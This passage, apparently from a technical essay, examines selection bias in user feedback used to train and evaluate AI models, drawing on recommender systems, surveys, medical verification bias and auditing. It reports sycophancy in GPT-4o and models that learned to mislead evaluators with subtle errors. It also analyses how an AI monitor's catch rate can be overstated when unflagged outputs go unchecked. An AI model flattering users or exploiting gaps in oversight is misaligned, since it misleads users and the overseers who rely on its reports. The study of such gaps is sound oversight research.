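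Selection through the timing of feedback seems to have contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users rate an answer during the conversation, before they discover whether an impulsive decision was a mistake. The ratings therefore rarely reflect later regret, and an answer that pleases at first but causes harm later counts as good.

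The episode also shows the danger of evaluating a system with the same kind of feedback that trained it. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the model. These results and the company's other tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users seemed to like it.

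### Separating what people like from what they react to

Reactions depend both on whether users like an answer and on whether they bother to react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained models to attract more "Love" reactions and tested them on users. One model raised the rate by 9.7% (0.0097 percentage points) and another by 28% (0.028 percentage points), so only about one answer in 1,000 received a "Love" to begin with.

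Among the ten most common uses, the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which were also the uses most closely associated with "Love" reactions in the training data. The researchers conclude that the reaction captures preferences in emotional or social conversations. Users may have liked the new answers more, or the models may have learned to write in ways that prompt reactions. The reaction rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

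Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to separate the two with a method called ImplicitRM. Their main example is copying. Users often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a good reply in a casual conversation, so a reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad will undervalue conversation. They write

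Y = Y* × T,

where Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, Y* is 1 if the user likes it, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to give feedback. The method works as follows:

1. One small neural network estimates the chance that a user likes each answer (the preference), and another estimates the chance that a user is inclined to give feedback on it (the propensity).
2. Every copied answer counts as liked, with an active user. Each uncopied answer is divided among three groups, in proportion to their estimated probabilities: liked with a passive user, disliked with an active user, and disliked with a passive user.
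3. Both networks train on these divided answers, and the process repeats.

The copying rate gives only the product of preference and propensity. Suppose users copy 20 of 100 similar answers. The table shows how the method would divide all 100 from two different pairs of starting estimates.

| Group | Preference 80%, propensity 25% | Preference 40%, propensity 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and copied | 20 | 20 |
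| Liked, user passive | 60 | 20 |
| Disliked, user active | 5 | 30 |
| Disliked, user passive | 15 | 30 |
| Liked in total | 80 | 40 |

Step 3 leaves both pairs unchanged. In the first column, 80 of the 100 answers count as liked, so the preference network is trained to predict 80%, as it already does. In the second column, it stays at 40% for the same reason. Any other pair whose product is 20% would also stay the same. The two networks are interchangeable in the method's equations, so a preference of 25% and a propensity of 80% would fit as well as the reverse.

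Wang and colleagues prove that their training loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But those probabilities include the chance that a user liked an answer without copying it, which the reward model is meant to estimate. The theorem doesn't show how to obtain these probabilities from copying data. As in positive-unlabelled learning, that requires an outside assumption about users' preferences or their propensity to copy.

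The method also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, users who like the answer are as inclined to give feedback as users who don't. This assumption fails if delighted users are more willing to react than disappointed ones.

The experiments don't test the uneven selection that motivates the method. Wang and colleagues simulated feedback on three datasets with known ratings. They set the probability that a user was active to 1 for liked answers and 0.5 for disliked ones. This difference doesn't affect the data, because a disliked answer goes uncopied whether or not the user is active. They then adjusted the share of liked answers that counted as copied by hiding or revealing some at random. As they describe the procedure, every liked answer had the same chance of appearing as copied, whether it answered a factual question or continued a chat, which is again the selected-completely-at-random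 assumption.

Within that limit, ImplicitRM did well. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as bad | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

On the first two datasets, some competing methods had a smaller average absolute error. The gain over treating uncopied answers as bad was largest when few liked answers appeared as copied. On UltraFeedback, the gain fell from about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers appeared as copied to 0.10 when 90% did.

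Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a safety test, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe responses 84% of the time when the reward model had treated uncopied answers as bad, 91% with the best competing method and 93% with ImplicitRM. Treating silence as disapproval therefore led to fewer safe responses. These results don't show that ImplicitRM can correct for users who react to some kinds of answer and not others.

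R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65 when the researchers stopped the propensity network from learning. They take this as evidence that propensities vary between answers, but the drop could also occur if all answers had the same propensity and the frozen network had the wrong value for it.

### Do complaints point to better training data?

Complaints could still help by identifying requests that a model handles badly. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini write new answers for 20,000 conversations in which users had complained, and for 20,000 chosen at random. They trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench.

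| Conversations from | Model | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, complaints | WildBench, random | WildBench, complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.37 | 6.53 | 28.9 | 28.7 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 6.02 | 5.87 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.19 | 6.38 | 28.7 | 28.0 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.96 | 5.77 | 56.2 | 51.7 |

For these models, the conversations that users complained about were no more useful overall than a random selection. On MT-Bench, they gave better results for Vicuna and worse results for Mistral. On WildBench, they never helped, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

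When GPT-4o-mini also saw what the user had complained about, the WildBench scores fell further, to between 23 and 41. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' result suggests another explanation, that the GPT-4 judge missed some of the improvements.

Training models directly to imitate answers that users praised and avoid those they criticized also gave mixed results. It raised Mistral's WildBench score from −19 to 12 with WildChat feedback but left it unchanged with LMSYS feedback. Vicuna's score fell in both cases, from 26 to 24 and 21.

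### Obvious and subtle errors in preference training

Many developers train on pairs of answers in which a person or a model has marked one as better. If d is the score of the better answer minus that of the worse one, a common loss is −ln σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Each pair pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − σ(d), the size of the loss's gradient with respect to d. This is 0.5 when the scores are equal, but only 0.018 once the model scores an obvious error 4 points lower. Training on a set of obvious errors therefore soon has little effect, which is a reason to look for wrong answers that are nearly right.

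People also mislabel nearly right answers most often, and wrong labels have a strong effect. When the gap is 4, a wrong label exerts a force of 0.98, about 55 times that of a correct label. If a fraction e of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, the gap d settles at ln((1 − e)/e). With 30% wrong labels, the gap is 0.85 and the better answer still scores higher, but the worse answer scores higher once more than half the labels are wrong.

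That can happen with subtle errors. In the study by Wen and colleagues, when the model trained on the task-specific reward argued for the wrong one of two answers, evaluators sided with it 65% of the time. If a developer used those judgments as preferences between the two answers, the gap would settle at −0.62, and further training would favour the wrong answer.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that training on overly difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% in experiments with four models on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, not people. The researchers identified difficult pairs by their high validation loss, which means that a model predicted their labels badly. A label can be hard to predict because the worse answer contains a subtle error, because the label is wrong, or because the two answers are about equally good. The result is therefore a reason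 to be careful with such pairs, but it doesn't show that training on correctly labelled subtle errors is harmful.

Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that subtle errors are useful for training when the check is reliable. Besides using rewards based on human judgment, they trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct, which penalizes subtle errors as much as obvious ones. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled the evaluators far less often.

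## Fields where the hidden labels were later recovered

When users ignore most wrong answers, the developer rarely finds out what they missed. In a few other fields, researchers later obtained the missing information by asking people about randomly chosen items, comparing a survey with an official count, or testing patients whom doctors would not normally have tested. They could then measure how wrong their conclusions from the original record had been.

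### Songs, coats and videos

Users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio could rate songs from one to five stars, and the service used the ratings to decide what to play next. In 2006, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked users to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000 (*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, 2012). They compared 5,400 users' ratings of these random songs with the ratings the same users had already chosen to give songs on the list.

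| Stars | Share of randomly drawn songs | Chance that a rating is on record | Share of songs that users chose to rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 1.4% | 31% |
| 2 | 24% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 3 | 15% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 4 | 6% | 6.3% | 16% |
| 5 | 3% | 22.5% | 24% |

The middle column contains the researchers' own estimates. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) shows the two distributions only as charts, but *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) reused them in a simulation, from which we can derive approximate percentages for random songs. We multiply those percentages by the recording rates to get the last column. Songs that users chose to rate average 2.9 stars, compared with 1.8 for random songs.

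In a questionnaire, 78% of users said that they very often rated songs they hated, compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about and 94% for songs they loved. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) explain in *Recommender Systems* that rating was the only way to influence what the station played, so users had a reason to rate both the songs they loved and the songs they hated. But low ratings also kept similar songs off the air, which probably explains why so few of the songs that users would have disliked were rated.

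Ignoring selection made predictions much worse. A model that ignored it was off by 1.21 stars on average when Marlin and colleagues tested it on random songs. The error fell to 0.71 when they gave a similar model the recording rates in the table, which they had estimated from the random ratings of 400 other participants. When the model had to adjust the rates itself, it still beat the model that ignored selection, but by much less, even when it started from the correct rates. It tended to treat nearly all the missing ratings as twos, which fits the earlier finding that recording rates can't be determined from this kind of record alone.

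Without the random songs, Marlin and Zemel would have chosen the wrong model. The model that ignored selection made the smallest errors on held-out songs that users had chosen to rate, but on random songs it did worse than both models that allowed for selection. *Recommender Systems* describes an extreme case in which only five-star ratings are recorded. A program that always predicts five stars would then have no measured error, even if every unrated song deserved one star.

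Schnabel and colleagues produced a similar reversal with film ratings. They filled in a complete table of ratings, revealed about 5% of them, with high ratings more likely to be revealed, and compared two flawed predictors. One gave five stars to some films that deserved one star, and the other gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four.

| Predictor's mistake | True average error | Average error on the visible ratings | Estimate after weighting by the known propensities |
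|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one-star films five stars | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Gives four-star films five stars | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The worse predictor looks far better on the visible ratings because one-star films rarely appear there.

They also ran an experiment with real choices, asking 290 crowd workers to find the coat they would most like to buy in an online shop with 300 coats. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 drawn at random. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) describes the distributions of ratings for chosen and random items as completely different for both songs and coats. But correcting for selection helped much less with coats. Weighting reduced the average error by 7% on the random coats (from 0.920 to 0.860) and by 30% on the Yahoo songs (from 1.154 to 0.810).

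The two corrections used different information. For songs, Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities from a small sample of random ratings. For coats, they used only recorded features such as the worker's age and the type of coat, which can't capture a worker's tendency to look at coats they already like. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this may not be the whole explanation.

Much of the improvement on songs may come from learning that people dislike most of them. Based on the percentages in the first table, a program that gave every song one star would have an average error of about 0.82, almost the same as the corrected model's 0.81. But Marlin and Zemel's corrected models also ranked randomly chosen songs better, so correction can do more than lower every prediction.

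Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, recorded how 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou reacted to nearly all of 3,327 videos. Over 15 days, they inserted the videos each user had not yet seen into that user's feed. They then hid parts of the record and repeated an evaluation of several recommendation methods. The ranking of the methods changed with the rule for what to hide, such as keeping mainly popular videos. It also changed with the amount hidden, even when they hid reactions at random. Filling the gaps with estimates solved the problem only in some cases.

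### How a tiny correlation ruins a large survey

Surveys have the same problem when people decide for themselves whether to respond. A formula that Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 shows exactly how large the resulting error is. Suppose that n people out of a population of N respond, so that the share responding is f = n/N. Let R be 1 for those who respond and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be each person's true answer. The average answer among respondents is the population average of RY divided by f. The survey's error is therefore

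(average of RY)/f − (average of Y) = Cov(R, Y)/f.

A covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. For R, which is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The formula holds for every sample, whatever made people respond.

In the earlier example, users rated 200 of 1,000 answers. If 840 of the 1,000 are good but only 60% of the rated ones are, the error is 0.60 − 0.84 = −0.24. The middle factor is √(0.8/0.2) = 2 and σ is √(0.84 × 0.16) = 0.37, so ρ is −0.33. That is a strong correlation, but a much weaker one can produce an equally large error when the share of answers rated is small.

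Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, applied the formula to surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The researchers took the true figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which counted the doses. By mid-May 2021, a survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round overestimated it by 14. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people had an error of 4.2 points. It recruited by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who were offline.

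The Facebook survey had 250,000 respondents out of 255 million adults, so the middle factor is about 32. The standard deviation of a yes/no answer is at most 0.5. Leaving aside the survey's weights, a correlation of only 0.17/(32 × 0.5), or about 0.011, is therefore enough to produce an error of 0.17. In a simple random sample, the correlation would typically be around 1/√N, which is 0.00006 here. A random sample of nine people would have a typical error of about 0.5/√9 = 0.17, the same as the survey of 250,000. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey's effective sample size in April was below ten.

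The survey's margin of error was nevertheless too small to see on their chart. The Census Bureau weighted its data by education and race and still got vaccine uptake badly wrong. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with 2,700. But small surveys can be wrong too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure.

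*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the American study, objects that the correlation doesn't account for errors other than biased sampling, or show whether a survey can track trends. Bradley and colleagues partly accept the first objection, agreeing that if people misreport their answers, the calculated ρ includes that error and is no longer strictly a correlation. On trends, they found that both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. But the Facebook survey became better at ranking states even as its national estimate got worse. The rank correlation between its order of the states and the official order rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

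Nobody can calculate ρ from the survey alone, because it depends on the answers of people who didn't respond. Bradley and colleagues could solve for ρ only by using the CDC's figure, and by then they already knew the survey's error. Until the true figure is available, ρ can only be a sensitivity parameter. Bradley and colleagues also note that ρ can change as more people get vaccinated, even if each person's willingness to respond stays the same. They had no direct way to calculate it for questions without an official count, such as whether people intended to get vaccinated.

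### Patients who never get the definitive test

In medicine, the result of a cheap test often determines who gets an expensive or invasive test that settles the diagnosis. If researchers judge the cheap test using only the patients who got both, their results will have *verification bias*. Suppose 1,000 patients take a cheap test with the following results.

| Result of cheap test | Disease | No disease | Total |
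|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Negative | 40 | 810 | 850 |

The test detects 60 of 100 cases, so its *sensitivity* is 60%. It correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients, so its *specificity* is 90%. Now suppose that doctors give the definitive test to everyone with a positive result but to only a random tenth of those with a negative one. Researchers would then see these patients:

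| Result of cheap test | Disease | No disease | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Negative | 4 | 81 | 85 |

Sensitivity now appears to be 94% (60/64) and specificity 47% (81/171). If doctors verified only the positive results, sensitivity would appear to be 100% and specificity 0%.

In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that uses the patients who didn't get the definitive test:

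1. Calculate how common the disease is among verified patients with each result. Here it is 60/150 for positive results and 4/85 for negative ones.
2. Apply those rates to all patients with the same result. This gives 60 cases among the 150 positives and 850 × 4/85 = 40 among the 850 negatives.
3. Recalculate the sensitivity as 60/(60 + 40) = 60% and the specificity as 810/(810 + 90) = 90%.

The correction assumes that verification is MAR, meaning that among patients with the same test result and recorded features, doctors' choice of whom to verify is unrelated to who has the disease. Suppose instead that doctors chose to verify the 85 negative patients because of worrying symptoms, and 20 of them had the disease. Without a record of the symptoms, the correction would estimate a sensitivity of 23% and 200 missed cases instead of 40. If doctors had recorded the symptoms, researchers could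 apply the correction separately to patients with and without them.

An AI monitor is in the same position when nobody checks the outputs it doesn't flag. The outputs correspond to patients, misbehaviour to the disease, the monitor to the cheap test and human review to the definitive one. The monitor's sensitivity is its catch probability π. If reviewers read only the 150 flagged outputs, they learn that 40% of the flags are correct. But any number of the 850 unflagged outputs could be bad, so π could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

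Checking some unflagged outputs at random makes the correction possible, but the correction can still be very imprecise when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a million outputs and 600 of the flags are correct. Reviewers also read 300 random unflagged outputs and find nothing wrong. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unflagged outputs that are bad is still about 1%, or almost 10,000 missed cases. At that limit, the monitor's catch probability would be only 6%.

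### When the decision hides the outcome

Judges deciding on bail can learn whether a defendant they release commits another offence, but not whether one they detain would have done so. In 2017, Lakkaraju et al. and Kleinberg et al. called this the *selective labels* problem and proposed evaluating algorithms on cases where decision makers disagree. Unlike the song ratings or the vaccine count, the missing outcomes never become fully available.

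De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that a model trained on released defendants estimates P(Y | X, released) instead of P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome and X the recorded features. Weighting can correct the difference if the features explain the judges' choices and every type of defendant has some chance of release. But in New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, which would leave no released cases of that type to weight.

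They propose using the experts' decision as the label in cases where experts almost always agree. They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and only investigated referrals have data on whether the child was later placed outside the home. When a referral had less than a 5% chance of investigation, the researchers labelled it low risk.

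On the real data, this made no difference to overall performance, probably because few referrals had such a low chance of investigation. The researchers then built an artificial version of the data in which call workers were confident about many more cases, and always right about them. A model trained only on the investigated referrals did badly on part of the full set, and testing it on investigated referrals alone didn't reveal this.

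The method depends on experts being right when they agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, warn that experts may instead agree because they share a mistaken belief, and that the observed data alone can't show which is the case. This is a serious obstacle to using the method on AI feedback. If overseers never object to a fluent answer with an invented reference, their silence is consistent, so the method would label the answer correct.

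### When people respond to the rule

Selective labels cause further trouble when a model changes the population it judges. For example, a lender's model may lead applicants to change their finances, and getting a loan may raise or lower a borrower's credit score. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. If the model's influence is weak enough, a lender who keeps retraining on new data from all applicants will reach a *stable* model, which is the best one for the population it produces.

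*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can fail when the lender sees repayment only for accepted applicants. In the paper's example, 90% of applicants have a feature x = −1 and 10% have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model estimates the chance of repayment as σ(θx), where σ is the logistic function and θ is between 0 and some maximum B. The lender accepts anyone whose estimated chance is at least one half.

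Training on all applicants sets θ to 0, and the lender accepts everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender accepts only people with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ up to B. If B is 3, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 5% chance of repaying, and the lender never sees the evidence that would correct this estimate. The model is artificially simple, since it can't give both groups a high chance of repaying. But nobody's behaviour changes in this example, so selection alone is enough to cause the failure.

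Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on a worst-case loss for rejected applicants. They bound their estimate of each rejected applicant's chance of repaying from accepted applicants with similar features, assuming a maximum rate at which the chance can change as the features change. They prove that retraining then stays within a bounded distance of the stable model. In a lending simulation based on credit scores, their method came closer to that model than training on accepted applicants alone.

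The assumed maximum rate is another sensitivity parameter, because it can't be estimated from the accepted applicants. In the simulation, setting it 50% too high increased the distance to the stable model from 0.21 to 0.28. Setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.16, but the limits may then exclude the true chance of repayment, and the guarantee no longer holds. In another experiment, the researchers estimated the rate from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

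### What carries over to AI feedback

Meng's formula and the correction for verification bias apply unchanged to AI feedback because they are arithmetic. The error given by Meng's formula can be especially large when ratings are as rare as they were for Google's coding assistant, where developers rated about 0.6% of answers. At that rate, the formula's middle factor is 13. If half of all answers were good, a correlation of 0.05 between an answer's quality and whether anyone rated it would put the estimated share of good answers off by 32 percentage points.

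The size and direction of the bias in other fields are a poor guide to the bias in AI feedback. LaunchCast's recorded ratings overrepresented songs people loved, whereas negative follow-up messages to the coding assistant outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. *Recommender Systems* argues that the form of the bias depends on what users gain by giving a rating. A developer who changes the feedback button, or what happens after someone clicks it, may therefore also change the bias.

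Asking people about random items also recovers less for AI answers than it did for songs. A music service wants to predict listeners' opinions, so it can learn what it needs by asking them. Marlin and colleagues found good agreement between about 1,700 ratings given during the study and the same people's earlier ratings of the same songs. But users' opinions don't determine whether a medical answer is correct. If the developer asked random users to rate random answers, the ratings would no longer depend on who chose to give feedback, but users would still approve errors they couldn't recognize. The equivalent of the definitive test is a reliable check of the answer itself, which may need several specialists or may not exist yet.

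The correction for verification bias also applies to a test and a group of patients at one point in time. A disease doesn't change when doctors start using a new test, but training an AI system on feedback tends to leave the errors that overseers miss. A catch probability measured on one version of the system may therefore be too high for the next.

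## Collecting and correcting feedback so that the selection is known

A developer who suspects that users have reported a skewed sample of errors can correct the existing feedback or collect new feedback differently. Correction takes little work, but most methods assume that feedback is missing at random (MAR), meaning that who responded depends only on recorded data. Choosing answers at random for review makes this assumption true by design, provided that reviewers judge everything they receive. A third approach uses differences between reviewers and requires assumptions about how they differ.

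### Corrections that assume MAR

*Inverse-propensity weighting* makes each rated answer stand for the unrated answers that resemble it. In the earlier example, users rated 120 of the 1,000 answers good and 80 bad. Suppose the 1,000 answers cover two topics.

| Topic | Answers | Rated | Rated good | Propensity | Weight per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 400 | 120 | 48 | 0.30 | 3.33 |
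| Other | 600 | 80 | 72 | 0.133 | 7.5 |

Let R_i be 1 if answer i has a rating and 0 otherwise, Y_i be 1 if the answer is good and 0 if it is bad, and e_i be its propensity. With N answers in total, the estimated share of good answers is

(1/N) Σ R_i Y_i / e_i.

The 48 good ratings for programming count as 160 good answers and the other 72 good ratings count as 540, so the estimated share of good answers is 70%. The raw share was only 60% because users rated a larger share of the answers about programming, the weaker topic.

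The *doubly robust estimator* adds a prediction m_i of the quality of every answer, rated or not. The prediction might come from a language model acting as a judge. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ [m_i + R_i (Y_i − m_i)/e_i].

The first term averages the judge's predictions, and the second uses the rated answers to correct that average. Suppose the judge predicts that 50% of programming answers and 80% of the others are good, for an overall average of 68%. Among the rated answers, these predictions imply 60 good ones on programming and 64 on the other topic, but the actual counts are 48 and 72. The weighted correction is (−12 × 3.33 + 8 × 7.5)/1,000, or 2 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 70%.

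If the developer wrongly used a propensity of 20% for both topics but had the correct predictions, 40% and 90%, the estimate would still be 70%. If the predictions were wrong too, it would be 66%. Under MAR, the bias is the average of (e − ê)(m − m̂)/ê, where the hats mark the developer's estimates, so it is zero if either the propensities or the predictions are right. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2007) points out that regression estimators from 1970s survey research already had this property.

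Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, tested what happens when one or both models are wrong. They simulated 10,000 outcomes in groups of ten, with a true average of 5. The table gives the mean squared error of each method.

| Correct models | Predictions alone | Inverse-propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
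|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Predictions only | 0.02 | 2.39 | 0.02 |
| Propensities only | 2.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 2.11 | 2.39 | 2.31 |

The doubly robust estimator isn't always the safest choice when both models are doubtful. In a smaller simulation with 1,000 outcomes, where both models were wrong, its error was 5.40, compared with 1.96 for the predictions alone.

Zeng and colleagues are mainly concerned that ratings from the same user or conversation tend to be alike, so 1,000 ratings may contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. They used 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversation trees in the OpenAssistant collection, which people had scored for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They hid some of the scores and tried to recover the averages. Intervals based only on the visible scores missed the true averages, and the doubly robust estimates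 came closer. For humour, the interval still missed the true average when they treated messages as independent, but included it when they allowed for similarity within conversations.

The researchers used a formula based on each message's content to choose which scores to hide, so the data satisfied MAR by construction. The test shows that the correction works when this assumption holds, but not that real users' silences satisfy it.

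### Raters who opt out

Feedback from paid raters can also be incomplete. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) cites two collections of conversations with AI systems. In DICES, the organizers excluded 19 of 123 raters (15.4%) for failing attention checks. In PRISM, 104 of 1,500 participants (6.9%) completed a background survey but gave no ratings.

Their method also accounts for the fact that the available raters and conversations may differ from those the developer cares about. It weights each completed rating by ω/e, where e is the chance that the rater completes it and ω is the frequency of such raters and conversations in the target population divided by their frequency in the sample. The predictions use *persona ratings*, which a language model produces when asked to judge as a person with given traits, such as age and background.

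The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true average in simulations that varied the dropout rate, the mismatch between populations and the quality of the persona ratings.

| Method | Synthetic data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the completed ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI, which combines human and automatic ratings but assumes MCAR | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, with ω and e estimated separately | 85% | 82% | 32% |
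| Doubly robust, with the ratio ω/e estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Estimating the ratio directly avoids dividing one uncertain estimate by another, which can produce extreme weights, especially when the recorded features summarize whole conversations. The plain average's failures can't all be due to opting out, because the populations also differed. In this test, the "human" ratings for PRISM came from GPT-5.

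Weighting assumes that, when raters and conversations have the same recorded features, the raters who drop out would have given the same ratings on average as those who stay. Suppose 100 raters with the same recorded features read the same reply, and 40 find it harmful. If half of those 40 are upset and quit, 20 of the remaining 80 raters (25%) call it harmful. The remaining raters all get the same weight, so weighting leaves the estimate at 25% instead of correcting it to 40%.

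### When the record leaves out the reason

The same failure can make a correction worse than no correction. In the example with two topics, weighting assumes that unrated answers are good at the same rate as rated ones, which is 40% for programming answers and 90% for the others. Suppose the true rates for unrated answers are 20% and 70%, because users stay silent when they can't follow an answer, and those answers are worse. Then 540 of the 1,000 answers, or 54%, are good. The raw ratings give 60%, 6 points too high, and both corrections give 70%, 16 points too high. A better prediction model wouldn't help, because it would still apply patterns from the rated answers to the unrated ones.

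Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured how quickly the correction becomes inaccurate. They took 10,232 model answers scored by GPT-4, labeled 62% of them good, and simulated users who click thumbs up or down. When response rates varied only by topic, inverse-propensity weighting misestimated the share of good answers by 0.2 percentage points. The error rose to 12, 25 and 31 points when dissatisfied users could be up to 3, 10 and 30 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. In the 10-times case, a Bayesian version of the topic correction gave 95% intervals about 6 points wide, and none of them contained the true share in 50 repetitions.

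Morandi and Viswanathan add prior beliefs about users: satisfied users respond about 7% of the time, and dissatisfied ones roughly two and a half times as often. The resulting intervals were about 40 points wide and contained the true value in all 50 repetitions. A feedback channel shows only how many thumbs up and thumbs down arrive. To convert those counts into response rates, the operator must already know how many users were satisfied, contrary to Morandi and Viswanathan's claim that operators can learn both facts from any feedback channel. The prior is therefore another sensitivity parameter, expressed as a distribution. It would mislead a developer whose users overlook errors, and when the simulation contained no selection bias, it raised the error from 0.2 to 12.5 points.

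### Choosing at random what people judge

A developer who randomly selects the answers people judge doesn't have to guess why people respond. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement with Validation Samples*, note that random selection guarantees MAR and that the researcher then knows every propensity. If every answer has the same chance of review, the doubly robust estimate is the average prediction for all the answers plus the average prediction error (human label minus prediction) on the reviewed ones. This is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference*, a popular way to combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. Because the propensities are correct, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

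Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this to plan evaluations in two stages. A language model rates all N answers, and people review a random fraction s of them. If the model's ratings explain a share R² of the variation in human ratings, the evaluation is as precise as n* human reviews alone when

1/n* = (1/N)[1 + (1 − R²)(1 − s)/s].

To match 200 human reviews with R² = 0.7, a developer needs only 65 reviews alongside 2,000 automatic ratings. Adding more automatic ratings can't reduce the number of reviews below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. A weaker judge saves fewer reviews. In Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues' test on DICES, GPT-5's persona ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, or an R² of about 0.18, so the developer would need about 166 reviews.

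The fraction reviewed can differ between types of answer. Kim gives an example with 500 answers on which the model predicts human ratings well (R² = 0.8) and 500 on which it predicts them badly (R² = 0.3). The design with the fewest reviews covers 33 of the first group and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. By the same formula, reviewing both groups at an equal rate would take about 101 reviews, so the saving is modest. A bad allocation makes a larger difference. Reviewing 150 of the first group and 45 of the second takes 195 reviews to reach the same precision.

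Every answer must have some chance of being reviewed. Dell and Rambachan warn against the common practice of sampling only texts that contain certain keywords, because nothing in the sample then represents the texts without them. Checking only the answers that users or a monitor have flagged has the same flaw. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) gives an example where such a check would have been falsely reassuring. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It hardly ever called an on-site job remote, so a check of the postings it had labelled remote would have found few errors. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and on-site jobs was nearly 40% too small.

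Farahat recommends sampling from both flagged and unflagged records and weighting the results. If auditors read half of the flagged answers and 1% of the unflagged ones, each error they find counts as two if the answer was flagged and as 100 if it was not. A few readings can then dominate the result. In Farahat's audit, one reading could represent 300 postings.

Auditors should also not see information that could sway them. Readers' judgments of whether a job was remote varied with pay about three times as steeply when they could see the salary, although Farahat considers this difference suggestive rather than conclusive. Similarly, auditors of AI answers should not see whether a user complained.

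When overseers reject options instead of rating answers, the computer can pick the option at random, as in the protocol by Yin and colleagues. For a long answer, it could pick one claim at random for the overseer to check, which would stop her from choosing the easiest one.

### Recording abstentions

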